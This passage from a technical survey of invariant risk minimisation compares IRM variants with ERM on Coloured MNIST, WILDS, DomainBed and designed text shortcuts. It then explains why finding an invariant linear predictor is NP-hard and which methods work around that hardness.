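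On Coloured MNIST with ResNet-18, accuracy was 64.7% for IRMv1, 66.8% for the worst-case version and 68.1% for the variance version. IRMv1's penalty on the training data was close to zero during the last 50 epochs, although its test results were worse than those of the other two. In a network with 0.3 million parameters, the worst-case version was the most accurate at 67.0%, followed by the variance version at 65.9% and IRMv1 at 65.7%. The paper suggests that the maximum over environments, whose gradient jumps when the worst environment changes, is harder to optimise in a large network.

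The paper also tested linear regressions with five invariant and five spurious inputs, in which the noise level of the environments varied. The error is the mean squared distance of the invariant weights from their true value of 1, so a model with all weights at zero has an error of 1:

| Environments | IRMv1 | Worst-case version |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 2 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| 0.2 and 0.6 | 1.42 | 1.01 |
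| 0.1, 0.5 and 1 | 0.68 | 0.43 |
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 | 1.18 | 0.74 |

Five similar environments were harder for both methods than two very different ones. The worst-case version did better than IRMv1 throughout, but with environments at 0.2 and 0.6 it was no better than a model with no weights. Each average comes from three runs, whose results varied a lot. The search for $\lambda$ covered only 1 and 10, so some of IRMv1's error may come from a penalty weight that was too small.

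## Benchmarks with two to thousands of environments

Real datasets often consist of many similar environments, such as hundreds of cameras or thousands of customers, and IRM has mostly done worse than ERM on these datasets.

### From three hospitals to 40,000 kinds of molecule

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, assembled ten datasets whose environments arose naturally. They compared ERM with IRM and with CORAL, a penalty on differences between environments in the means and covariances of a network's features. These are the scores on new environments for seven of the datasets:

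| Dataset and environments | Training environments | Examples per environment (average) | ERM | IRM | CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue samples, by hospital | 3 | 101,000 | 70.3 | 64.2 | 59.5 |
| Poverty from satellite images, by country | 13–14 | 740 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Cell images, by experiment | 33 | 1,230 | 29.9 | 8.2 | 28.4 |
| Wildlife photos, by camera | 243 | 534 | 31.0 | 15.1 | 32.8 |
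| Product reviews, by reviewer | 1,252 | 196 | 53.8 | 52.4 | 52.9 |
| Code completion, by repository | over 5,300 | 18 | 67.9 | 64.3 | 65.9 |
| Molecules, by chemical scaffold | over 40,000 | 4 | 27.2 | 15.6 | 17.9 |

(The poverty scores are correlations. The wildlife scores are F1 scores averaged over species, so rare species count as much as common ones. The molecule scores are average precision and the rest are accuracies, with the reviews scored by the reviewer at the 10th percentile. For code and molecules, the examples per environment are averages over the whole dataset.)

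IRM scored below ERM on all seven. It beat ERM only on a dataset of online comments, and Koh and colleagues attribute that gain to their oversampling of a minority group. These results are several years old and come from networks such as ResNet-50. IRMv1 again ranked well below ERM in the later comparison of Pareto IRM with other methods on six WILDS datasets.

The gap between IRM and ERM does not grow with the number of environments. IRM scored almost 75% lower than ERM with 33 experiments and 50% lower with 243 cameras, but only 3% lower with 1,252 reviewers. The cell and wildlife images have many classes and few examples of each per environment. The cell images cover 1,139 genetic treatments, with about one image of each per experiment, and the wildlife photos have 182 classes. This may explain the large gaps, but the datasets also differ in many other ways.

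The hospital benchmark, by contrast, has few environments and plenty of data from each. Over ten runs, IRM trailed by a little under two standard errors. On a fourth hospital, which Koh and colleagues used to choose settings, IRM was slightly ahead, 86.2% to 84.9%.

On the wildlife photos, IRM also did badly on new images from the training cameras, scoring 22.4 against ERM's 47.0. A model that gives up a shortcut should do somewhat worse on familiar cameras and better on new ones, so doing much worse on both suggests that training went wrong. *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) offers a general hypothesis for such results, that minimising the loss and a penalty together can leave the training loss too high. It proposes minimising the penalty only among models at a stationary point of the ordinary loss. But giving up a useful shortcut also raises the training loss,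 so this constraint may preserve the shortcut too.

Koh and colleagues tried penalty weights of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 for IRM. On most datasets the search selected 1, far below the minimum of about 62 on Coloured MNIST. Many of these models may therefore have had a penalty too weak to enforce invariance, in which case their scores are weak evidence of how well an invariant predictor would do.

### Two cameras per batch

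For IRM and CORAL, Koh and colleagues built each batch by drawing a few environments and then, by default, eight examples from each. A wildlife batch of 16 photos would therefore include only two of the 243 cameras, and a poverty batch of 64 examples would include eight countries. A batch of 32 tissue samples could come from at most three hospitals.

This sampling stops the bias of the squared penalty from growing with the total number of environments, because the $E$ in $E s^2/B$ becomes the number of environments in the batch. But eight examples still give a noisy estimate. If the code multiplies the average derivatives of two groups of four, the noise near invariance is $s^2/4$, so a violation $g$ has to exceed $s/2$ to stand out in one batch.

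Each camera also appears in few of the training updates. If an epoch had the usual number of batches, the 12 epochs of training would contain about 97,000 updates, and each camera would appear in about 800 of them. Because the sampling gives every camera equal weight, each photo from a camera with ten photos would appear about 640 times, while most photos from the camera with the most photos (8,494) would appear once or not at all.

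CORAL used the same sampling and scored slightly above ERM on the wildlife photos, so the sampling alone cannot explain IRM's failure there. CORAL did almost as badly as IRM on the molecules, where the sampling may be part of the problem because a typical scaffold has fewer than eight molecules.

Koh and colleagues suspect the estimate of the IRM penalty. They note that it can be too low when the examples come without replacement from a small environment, though they say this needs further investigation. A plain square could only be too high, so this fits the product of two half-batches. For a camera with $N$ photos, the expected product is

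$$\bar h^2 - \frac{s^2}{N-1},$$

where $\bar h$ is the average derivative over the $N$ photos and $s^2$ is their variance. With $s^2 = 1$, the error is −0.005 for a camera with the median number of photos, 194, and −0.25 for a camera with five.

The expected penalty can now be negative, and the optimiser can lower it by increasing the variance. Suppose that, in a two-class problem with the logistic loss, the network classifies all but one of a camera's photos correctly with an output of about 1.3, and misclassifies the remaining photo with an output of size $m$. For large $m$, the average loss grows by $m/N$, while the expected penalty falls by $0.56\,m/N$. Once the penalty weight $\lambda$ exceeds about 1.8, a more confident mistake therefore lowers the training objective. Three of the four weights in the search were above this value. To lower the objective this way, the network has to single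 out one photo, which is easiest when a camera has few photos and each appears hundreds of times during training.

### DomainBed and the choice of settings

DomainBed has few environments but tunes hyperparameters much more carefully. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who had both helped to invent IRM, used it to compare nine methods on seven image datasets, training 45,900 networks. With hyperparameters chosen on data from the training environments, ERM averaged 67.0% and IRM 66.0%. No method beat ERM's average by more than one point under any of the paper's ways of choosing hyperparameters.

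IRM's best result came on Coloured MNIST. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose settings using data from the test environment, IRM's accuracy on Coloured MNIST rose from 51.8% to 70.2%, while ERM's rose from 52.0% to 58.5%. This put IRM slightly ahead on average across all seven datasets, at 69.2% against 68.9%. Without Coloured MNIST, the averages would be about 69% for IRM and 70.7% for ERM.

Later tables show similar results. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022) reports averages of 63.3% for ERM and 61.6% for IRM on five of the datasets, each with only four or six environments. The original scores on the same five average 63.8% and 62.5%. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) lists identical ERM scores and standard errors for these five datasets, so the two papers probably reused the same runs and should count as one piece of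 evidence.

Medical data show a similar contrast between designed and natural environments. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) found that methods of this kind could beat ERM in limited settings when the researchers had added the misleading signal themselves, but did much worse on real medical images.

### Two designed environments for text

Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, got much better results from IRMv1 with only two environments. They used a frozen pretrained language model, DistilBERT, to turn each text into 768 numbers, and trained a linear classifier on those numbers. The tasks were to predict the topic of a news article, the genre of a film, and whether readers found a book review helpful. The training sets had 70,000 to 101,000 texts, split equally between the two environments.

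They created shortcuts in three ways:

- **Inserted word:** They put a neutral word such as "moon" or "sun" before common words like "the". It matched the label in 70% of the texts in one environment and 90% in the other, but never at test time. They also flipped 20% of the training labels to make the text itself less informative.
- **Confounding:** A hidden variable influenced both the label and the inserted word. The word misreported this variable 1% of the time in one environment and 10% in the other, and always at test time.
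- **Selection:** They inserted nothing, but chose texts so that the star rating or the length fitted the label in 70% or 90% of cases. The test set contained only texts where it did not fit.

The table gives accuracies in per cent:

| Shortcut and task | ERM, familiar data | IRMv1, familiar data | ERM, shortcut reversed | IRMv1, shortcut reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted word, books | 81.4 | 75.8 | 11.7 | 67.2 |
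| Inserted word, news | 81.0 | 76.9 | 41.7 | 79.8 |
| Inserted word, films | 81.2 | 79.0 | 14.7 | 72.8 |
| Confounding, books | 86.9 | 83.3 | 50.1 | 63.8 |
| Confounding, news | 86.2 | 74.5 | 24.4 | 69.9 |
| Confounding, films | 74.0 | 71.8 | 62.2 | 69.1 |
| Selection, books | 84.3 | 78.8 | 54.4 | 72.1 |
| Selection, news | 92.6 | 88.1 | 75.6 | 83.6 |
| Selection, films | 79.4 | 71.6 | 20.9 | 70.1 |

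IRMv1 won all nine comparisons under the reversed shortcut, by 6.9 to 58.1 points, and lost 2.2 to 11.7 points on familiar data.

These results are somewhat optimistic because Grunenwald and colleagues chose $\lambda = 100$ based on accuracy under the reversed shortcut. The same kind of selection helped IRM a lot on Coloured MNIST. Nearby values usually gave similar results, but for news articles with a selection shortcut and 20% label noise, accuracy was 79.7% at $\lambda = 100$ and 61.2% at 125.

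The confounding results are also less certain than the others. Grunenwald and colleagues write that IRM beat ERM throughout their search for $\lambda$, but ERM is ahead in all 12 confounding cases in their table. For news articles with 20% label noise, the table lists 81.4% for ERM and 77.0% for IRMv1 at $\lambda = 100$. These figures are hard to reconcile with the main experiment, where ERM scored 24.4% and IRMv1 scored 69.9%.

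They also varied how much the shortcut's reliability differed between the two environments. For the inserted word and for selection, they kept the average reliability at 85% and widened the gap, for example to 75% and 95%. With no gap, the shortcut is equally reliable in both environments, so IRM cannot detect it and behaves like ERM. They report that a very small gap was often enough for the penalty to start working and that accuracy tended to rise as the gap widened. For confounding, the stated range of gaps cannot be right, because a gap of 0.18 around an average error rate of 0.05 would make one of the error rates negative.

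However, IRM can still fail with two designed environments. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* reports an image experiment with correlations of +90%, +80% and −90%, in which IRM scored 21.5% and ERM 21.1% in the reversed environment.

### Why 768 dimensions did no harm

With two environments and 768 inputs, the IRMv1 penalty for a binary classifier has at least 766 flat directions near a solution with zero penalty. This was harmless here because, by design, only one property of the data changed between the environments. The ordinary loss determines the weights in the flat directions, and does so correctly as long as those features relate to the label in the same way in every environment.

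The news task needs only two environments, even though it has four topics and four inserted words. All four words become more reliable together from one environment to the other, so no combination of them keeps the same relation to the label. The number of environments needed depends more on how many properties change independently than on how many inputs carry the shortcut.

Each environment also had at least 35,000 texts, or about 45 for each weight of a binary classifier. A linear classifier of this size cannot memorise that many texts, so the penalty doesn't vanish as it does for a large network that fits every example.

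Finally, the frozen encoder already contains useful features, and the penalty cannot destroy them. IRMv1 had the same advantage on Coloured MNIST when it used frozen Bonsai features. Grunenwald and colleagues froze the encoder to isolate the effect of the objective, and they leave fully trained language models to future work.

Their accuracy scores cannot show whether IRMv1 escaped the trap near zero output, but the cross-entropy would.

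### Less artificial shortcuts

Grunenwald and colleagues then used a naturally occurring shortcut, the link between gender and profession in short biographies. They paired professions, such as physician and nurse, and trained a classifier to tell them apart. In 99% of the biographies in one training environment and 80% in the other, the person had the gender more common in that profession. At test time, everyone had the less common gender. Average accuracy over ten pairs was 43.4% for ERM and 78.8% for IRMv1.

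IRMv1's gain over ERM was larger when DistilBERT represented the two professions similarly (44 points, against 27 for dissimilar pairs), because ERM then relied more on gender. IRMv1 beat ERM on average for every pair, but it reached only 47.1% for attorney and paralegal. For DJ and paralegal, its gain of 6.6 points had a standard deviation of 13.2. Although the gender shortcut occurs naturally, Grunenwald and colleagues constructed the environments by resampling the biographies to get the proportions they wanted. They also flipped a quarter of the training labels to make models more likely to rely on gender.

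The last experiment used actors' names as the shortcut in film reviews. The names appeared in 5% of the reviews overall, with Morgan Freeman's usually in positive reviews and Adam Sandler's usually in negative ones. They matched the sentiment every time in one environment and 85% of the time in the other.

| Method | Accuracy over all test conditions | Accuracy lost when the name is misleading |
|---|---|---|
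| ERM | 73.9% | 18.6 points |
| IRMv1, $\lambda = 10$ | 74.5% | 14.6 points |
| IRMv1, $\lambda = 100$ | 70.4% | 4.9 points |

The 4.9-point drop makes the larger penalty look better than it was, because it averages two opposite effects. A misleading name lowered accuracy on negative reviews by 14.8 points but raised it on positive reviews by 5.1. The classifier had started to treat Adam Sandler's name as a sign of a positive review. The names also carry meaning from DistilBERT's pretraining, which may be why one penalty weight does not suit both classes.

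### Why many natural environments can be worse than two designed ones

Natural environments often have too little data to reveal a small difference. Suppose that a shortcut is right with probability $p$ on average and $p + \delta$ in one environment. For a classifier that uses only the shortcut, the violation in that environment exceeds the sampling noise when

$$n_e > \frac{p(1-p)}{\delta^2}.$$

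With reliabilities of 70% and 90%, $\delta$ is 0.1 and 16 examples per environment are enough. If the environments differ by a tenth as much, each environment needs 1,600 examples. With $p = 0.8$, the smallest detectable $\delta$ is 0.2 percentage points for 40,000 book reviews, 3 points for a camera with 194 photos, and 14 points for a batch of eight examples.

Using many environments together can make up for some of this. If 243 cameras with 194 photos each all deviated by the same $\delta$, an unbiased estimate of the average penalty could detect deviations of about 1 point. But a batch with two cameras contains only a tiny part of that evidence, so the optimiser has to collect the rest over many noisy steps.

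Cameras also differ in lighting, colour, angle, background and vegetation, so there may be many spurious dimensions. In the Gaussian model, the number of environments has to exceed the number of spurious dimensions, which nobody knows for real photographs. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* makes the same point about medical images.

The species also appear with different frequencies at different cameras, which can stop an animal's shape from being an invariant predictor of its species. Suppose a detector identifies either of two species correctly 80% of the time. At a camera where both are equally common, a photo labelled as the first species has an 80% probability of showing it. At a camera where the first species makes up 10% of the animals, the probability is 31%. No single classifier on the detector's output gives the right probabilities at both cameras,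 so IRM penalises the detector even though it ignores the background. Grunenwald and colleagues kept the class proportions equal in all environments to avoid this conflict.

The environments may also overlap too little. Kamath and colleagues cite an argument by Ahuja, Wang and colleagues that IRM can beat ERM only when the environments overlap substantially. A fixed camera takes all its photos against the same background, so a network can recognise the camera and learn a separate rule for it. The two halves of a designed text dataset contain the same kinds of text, so it is much harder for a network to tell them apart and learn a separate rule for each.

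Earlier text experiments support this explanation. As Grunenwald and colleagues recount, Dranker, He and Belinkov (2021) tested IRM on deciding whether one sentence follows from another. IRM helped little when the environments were natural genres of text, but did better when the researchers constructed environments that differed in how common a known bias was.

Researchers still use natural environments in applications. In *RMBRec*, Cai, Cheng and colleagues (2026) treat views, additions to a shopping cart and purchases as environments for a recommender system. They chose the V-REx penalty over IRMv1, citing earlier evidence that V-REx is more stable. However, views are a much noisier sign of interest than purchases, and V-REx would also penalise that difference in noise.

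### Varying only the number of environments

These benchmarks cannot isolate the effect of $E$. The hospital dataset has about 500 times as many examples per environment as the reviewer dataset, and the two also differ in the kind of shift, the number of classes, the network and the score. Even within one dataset, adding environments either reduces $n_e$ or increases the total number of examples.

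One experiment in *WILDS* comes close to isolating the effect of the number of environments. For the poverty maps, Koh and colleagues kept the number of training images the same but drew them from all 23 African countries in the dataset instead of 13 or 14. ERM's correlation with actual wealth in the test countries rose from 0.78 to 0.83, and in rural areas from 0.46 to 0.60. But the additional countries included the test countries, so the gain may come from training on images of those countries and not from the larger number of environments. Koh and colleagues did not repeat the experiment with IRM.

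Zhang and colleagues increased the number of environments in Coloured MNIST from two to three and saw accuracy fall, but the shift in that dataset is artificial. The wildlife photos would allow a cleaner test. One could train on 10, 50 or 100 cameras, with the same number of photos from each camera and two cameras in every batch. A second series, with the total number of photos held fixed as cameras are added, would show how much of any change came from the larger dataset. Both series would need an ERM run with the same sampling, because more cameras should help ERM too.

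## Finding an invariant linear predictor is NP-hard with only two environments

More cameras or longer training can make up for too little data or too few optimisation steps, but one form of the search for an invariant predictor stays hard even with infinite data. In *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025) prove that no fast algorithm can always tell whether two environments share a linear invariant predictor, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

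### The decision problem

The problem starts from exact second moments in two environments: the matrices $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_2$ for the $d$ inputs, and the vectors $b_1$ and $b_2$ of their covariances with the label. For a subset $S$ of the inputs, least squares in environment $e$ gives the weights

$$\beta^{(e,S)}_S = (\Sigma_{e,S})^{-1}\, b_{e,S}$$

and zero outside $S$, where $\Sigma_{e,S}$ and $b_{e,S}$ keep only the entries for inputs in $S$. The question is whether any subset satisfies

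$$\beta^{(1,S)} = \beta^{(2,S)} \neq 0.$$

In the regression with $X_1$ and $X_2$ and variances of 10 and 20, $X_1$ alone is such a subset. $X_2$ alone is not, because its weight changes from 0.952 in one environment to 0.976 in the other.

Checking one subset is easy, but the number of subsets doubles with every new input. Ten inputs have 1,024 subsets and 50 have about $10^{15}$, which would take 36 years to check at a million per second.

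### What NP-hard means

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size, such as $d^3$. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems where every yes answer has a proof that can be checked in polynomial time. Here the proof would be the subset $S$, and the check would be two regressions. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP. P = NP would mean that every problem in NP has a polynomial-time algorithm.

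The usual way to prove hardness is a reduction, a fast translation of a known NP-hard problem into the new one. Gu and colleagues start from 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true or false to a set of variables makes every clause in a list true. Each clause consists of three variables or negated variables, and it is true if at least one of the three is true.

### From a logic formula to two covariance matrices

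Take the formula

$$(a \text{ or } b \text{ or } c) \ \text{ and } \ (\text{not } a \text{ or } b \text{ or } c).$$

Each clause rules out one of the eight assignments, so six remain.

The translation creates one "option" input for each way of satisfying each clause. A clause with three different variables can be satisfied in seven ways, so two clauses give 14 option inputs. One more input acts as a counter, for a total of 15. In general, $m$ clauses give $d = 7m+1$ inputs.

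In the first environment, the inputs are uncorrelated, with variance 1, and each has a covariance of 1 with the label. (The paper prints an identity matrix for these covariances, but the proof needs a vector of ones.) Least squares therefore gives every input in any chosen subset a weight of 1. An invariant subset must produce the same weights in the second environment.

There, every input has variance $5d = 75$. Two option inputs have a covariance of 1 if they conflict, by belonging to the same clause or giving a variable different values, and 0 otherwise. The counter has a covariance of 0.5 with every option. The covariance with the label is 75.5 for each option and $75 + m/2 = 76$ for the counter.

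Weights of 1 are optimal in the second environment if, for every chosen input, its variance plus its covariances with the other chosen inputs equals its covariance with the label:

| Chosen inputs | Sum for an option (needs 75.5) | Sum for the counter (needs 76) | Invariant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compatible options | 75 | not chosen | No |
| One option and the counter | 75.5 | 75.5 | No |
| Two conflicting options and the counter | 76.5 | 76 | No |
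| Two compatible options and the counter | 75.5 | 76 | Yes |

If a subset leaves out the counter, the sums for the options are whole numbers and cannot equal 75.5. If it includes the counter, the counter's own sum forces the subset to contain exactly two options. These two options must be compatible, so they come from different clauses and together describe an assignment that satisfies the formula. The six solutions correspond to six invariant subsets, out of 32,767 non-empty ones.

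A formula with no solution gives a regression with no invariant subset. For example, the eight clauses on $a$, $b$ and $c$, one for each pattern of negations, together rule out all eight assignments. The regression built from them has 57 inputs, and none of its $1.4\times10^{17}$ non-empty subsets is invariant. Writing down the matrices takes only a few thousand steps, so a fast test for invariant subsets would also give a fast test for 3SAT.

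### What does not make the problem easier

The problem stays hard even when at most one non-empty invariant subset exists, so the hardness does not require having many such subsets to choose from, although the proof for this case uses a randomised reduction. The problem also stays hard if the noise variance has to be equal across environments, or if each input is correlated with only a few others.

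With finite data, one can recognise an invariant subset only if the other subsets violate invariance by a large enough margin. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026) makes this an explicit condition for recovery. Gu and colleagues show that the problem remains computationally hard with such a margin, even if the margin shrinks more slowly than any chosen power of $1/d$.

Approximating the answer to within a relative squared error of $1/(20d)$ is also NP-hard. The correct weights in the construction are all 0 or 1, so rounding an estimate this accurate reveals the subset and therefore solves the 3SAT problem. In sparse regression, by contrast, methods such as the lasso, which penalises the sum of the absolute weights, can predict well without identifying the right subset.

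### Methods that search through subsets

Invariant causal prediction (ICP), which Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen introduced in 2016, tests every subset of the inputs for invariance and reports the inputs that all the accepted subsets share. With a chosen probability, such as 95%, these are all true causes of the label. If the environments differ too little, the accepted subsets may share no inputs, and ICP then reports nothing. *Bayesian Hierarchical Invariant Prediction* (2025) timed ICP on random causal graphs with 3 to 20 variables and found that its running time grew exponentially.

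A greedy search adds one input at a time, so with 50 inputs it tests at most 1,275 subsets. But it can go wrong at the first step. In a simulation in *sHAIL-Causal* (2026), the empty set had an invariance score of 0.1617 (lower is better), while one of the true causes alone had a score of 0.1663. Adding a correct input made the score worse because the cause that was still missing affected the residuals differently in each environment. Restarting the search does not help if every restart uses the same kind of step.

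Environment-invariant linear least squares (EILLS), from *Environment Invariant Linear Least Squares* (2023) by Fan, Fang, Gu and Zhang, puts the subset into the training objective. Let $g_e = \Sigma_e v - b_e$, which is half the gradient of the squared loss in environment $e$. Apart from weights for the environments, the EILLS penalty is

$$\sum_e \sum_{j:\, v_j \neq 0} g_{e,j}^2.$$

The EILLS invariance penalty is zero if every input the predictor uses has a zero gradient in every environment. The ordinary loss then helps to choose among the invariant predictors, so EILLS does not rely on the intersection of the accepted subsets.

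With finitely many environments, EILLS recovers the causal weights at the same statistical rate as ordinary regression. This requires every subset of inputs that contains a harmful spurious input to have different least-squares weights in at least two environments. The guarantee holds only for the global minimum, and finding that exactly takes a search whose running time is exponential in $d$. A later relaxation of the subset choice lets gradient descent work well in practice, but without a guarantee.

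### Does the theorem apply to IRMv1?

One can make the EILLS penalty smooth by replacing the condition $v_j \neq 0$ with a factor $v_j^2$:

$$\sum_e \sum_j v_j^2\, g_{e,j}^2.$$

This polynomial is zero for exactly the same predictors, so finding a non-zero predictor with zero penalty is still NP-hard, but the search is now over a non-convex surface instead of a list of subsets. With a single environment, the least-squares solution for each of the $2^d$ subsets has zero penalty. Adding a second environment raises the penalty for most of these solutions, and some may remain local minima.

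IRMv1 adds up the terms before squaring them:

$$4\sum_e \Big(\sum_j v_j\, g_{e,j}\Big)^2.$$

Positive and negative terms can now cancel. In the 15-input example, suppose one option has a weight of 0.239 and the counter has a weight of −0.157. Neither gradient is zero in either environment, but the weighted gradients cancel in both, so the IRMv1 penalty is zero. The least-squares weights for these two inputs differ between the environments.

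Such a predictor exists for any formula with at least two clauses, whether or not the formula has a solution, and can be found by solving a cubic equation. The existence question that is NP-hard for subsets is therefore easy for IRMv1 in this construction. The theorem does not show how hard it is to minimise the full IRMv1 objective, which also includes the loss.

The hardness result does apply to one version of the original IRM problem. *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data* (Zhang, Mazumder and Taeb, 2026) points out that if the representation can only select inputs and the loss is the squared error, IRM's constraint requires equal least-squares weights in all environments, which is Gu and colleagues' condition. If the representation can be any linear map, the single feature $0.239 \times \text{option} - 0.157 \times \text{counter}$ satisfies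 the constraint. This second version avoids this particular hardness by accepting more predictors, including some that use spurious inputs.

### What more environments change

Adding environments can't remove the worst case, because the new ones may repeat the first. The construction also shows that the problem remains NP-hard even when the inputs are uncorrelated in all but one environment.

Adding different environments can reduce the number of invariant subsets. In a synthetic example in *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025), two environments left several candidates and a third left only one. Finding the invariant subset can still be hard when only one remains.

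With enough varied environments, the search itself becomes easy. If input $j$ belongs to an invariant subset with weights $v$, then

$$\sum_k \Sigma_{e,jk}\, v_k = b_{e,j} \quad \text{for every } e.$$

Two environments give only two equations for $d$ unknowns, but $d$ sufficiently different environments determine $v$ completely. One can then solve the system for each $j$ and test the inputs with non-zero weights. For 50 inputs and 50 environments, this requires solving 50 systems of linear equations instead of checking $10^{15}$ subsets.

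This works only if the covariances of input $j$ with the other inputs change in enough independent ways across environments. They do not in the two-variable regression, where the equation for $X_1$ is $v_1 + v_2 = 1$ in every environment, so adding environments gives no new equation for $X_1$. With finite data, small differences between environments would also make the solutions very sensitive to noise.

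### Invariance-guided regularisation

Gu and colleagues respond to their own theorem with a method for a restricted class of problems, invariance-guided regularisation (IGR). In its simplest form, it regresses the label on each input separately in every environment and measures how much the resulting predictions vary. This gives each input a number $w_j$, which is zero if its separate regression weight never changes. IGR then minimises

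$$\frac{1}{2E}\sum_e R^e(v) + \gamma \sum_j w_j\, |v_j|.$$

This is a lasso with a different penalty for each input, so it is convex and has no bad local minima. At $\gamma = 0$, it gives the ERM solution. If the causes are uncorrelated with each other in every environment, their separate weights are constant and their penalty is zero. A large enough $\gamma$ then removes all the harmful spurious inputs, provided the environments satisfy the identification condition for EILLS.

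One of the paper's examples has a cause $X_1$ and two effects of the label, $X_2$ and $X_3$, whose strengths differ between two environments. The values of $w_j$ are 0, 1/6 and 5/12. (The paper gives 1/4 for $X_3$, which does not match its formula.) Between the ERM solution and the causal one, the weights change continuously:

| $\gamma$ | Weights on $X_1$, $X_2$, $X_3$ | Error in environment 2 | Error if both effects change sign there |
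|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.43, 0.75, 0.29 | 0.68 | 3.49 |
| 2 | 0.78, 0.38, 0 | 0.73 | 1.66 |
| 3.5 or more | 1, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The middle setting loses little accuracy in the familiar environment and avoids more than half of the damage when the effects reverse. For any $\gamma$, IGR can also be interpreted as protecting against the worst case when the covariance of each input $j$ with the label may differ from its average by up to $\gamma w_j$.

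Causes are often correlated, and then their separate weights can vary too. The general version therefore uses the smallest variation across all subsets of up to $k$ inputs that contain input $j$. With 199 inputs and $k = 2$, there are 19,900 subsets to check. The method recovers the causal weights if every cause belongs to some invariant subset of at most $k$ inputs. This holds, for example, if the causes fall into groups of at most $k$ with no correlation between groups. The logic construction violates this condition for small $k$, because every invariant subset there contains $m+1$ inputs.

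When the condition holds and the number of inputs is well below the number $n$ of examples per environment, the error in the weights is at most of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{d\,(\log n + k\log d)}{n}}.$$

So IGR is efficient in computation and data, but only for problems with this structure. It also penalises, and may remove, any cause that does not belong to a small invariant subset.

Gu and colleagues tested IGR with $k = 2$ on share prices and climate records. In the share-price test, they predicted the daily returns of two property companies from other shares, training on two 100-day periods and testing on four later ones. They scored each method by its $R^2$ in the worst test period, which is negative if the method does worse than always predicting zero. IGR averaged 0.13 and 0.05 for the two companies. A causal method for time series scored 0.05 and −0.06, and three other methods designed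 for changing environments had negative scores for both.

On the climate data, with 1950 and 2000 as training years and 2020 as the test year, IGR's errors were 2.5% to 3.4% lower than those of the next best method. Results were similar for $k = 1$, 2 and 3, so the larger search added little. The experiments didn't include IRMv1 or EILLS. Because the true causes are unknown, the experiments measure how stable the predictions were, not whether IGR found the right inputs.

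### Exact search without checking every subset

Zhang, Mazumder and Taeb still search for the exact best subset, but try to avoid checking most subsets. They represent each input by a variable that is 1 if the subset contains it and 0 if not. The solver fixes some of these variables and lets the rest take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem convex. The minimum of this convex problem is a lower bound on the score of every subset that matches the fixed variables. If the bound is no lower than the best score found so far, the solver discards all of those subsets. With ten of 50 variables fixed, this removes about $10^{12}$ subsets.

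If the solver stops early, the gap between the bound and its best subset limits how far that subset can be from the optimum. Because the problem is NP-hard, some instances would still take impractically long to solve unless P = NP. Zhang and colleagues report that their estimator recovered the causes more accurately than competing methods as the number of inputs grew, and that its running times were competitive.

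Their invariance score compares prediction errors as well as least-squares weights across environments, which helps when the weights alone are misleading. Suppose a cause and independent noise each contribute a variance of 0.5 to the label, and a spurious input is $s$ times the label plus noise of variance 1. With $s = 0.5$ in one environment and $s = 2$ in the other, the spurious input's regression weight is 0.4 in both. Its errors are 0.8 and 0.2, which average 0.5, the same as the cause's error, so EILLS cannot distinguish between them. The new score rejects the spurious input because its errors differ between environments. But it would also penalise $X_1$ in the two-variable regression, as V-REx does.

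ICP can miss differences in the weights because it tests the residuals of a pooled regression. In another example from Zhang and colleagues, a non-causal input has a weight of 0.2 in one environment and 0.8 in the other, but the pooled residuals have the same distribution in both. ICP accepts this input as an invariant subset. It also accepts the true cause, and because the two subsets share no inputs, it reports no causes.

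### Hard cases and ordinary ones

The problem is NP-hard in the worst case, but extra assumptions about the data can make it tractable. *Causal Invariance Learning via Efficient Nonconvex Optimization* (2024) gives an efficient algorithm for a non-convex problem based on equal prediction errors. Zhang and colleagues note that this method requires the whole system to be linear and the environments to differ through a specific kind of additive intervention.

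Zhou and colleagues construct related problems with two environments and one invariant direction. Exhaustive search can recover this direction from a moderate number of examples, but any polynomial-time method that did the same would contradict an assumption about the hardness of sparse recovery. They do not derive this assumption from an established conjecture, so the result is more tentative than the NP-hardness theorem.

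In their simulations, which used 20 inputs, four of them invariant, difficulty varied widely between problems. On hard instances, the best fast method needed up to 27 times as many examples as exhaustive search. But as the largest difference between environments increased from 0.1 to 0.6, the share of invariant inputs identified rose from 20%, the rate expected from guessing, to 100%.

IRMv1's success on text with 768 inputs and two environments is consistent with the theorem, because IRMv1 did not have to find an exactly invariant subset. The inputs in such data also need not encode a difficult logic formula.
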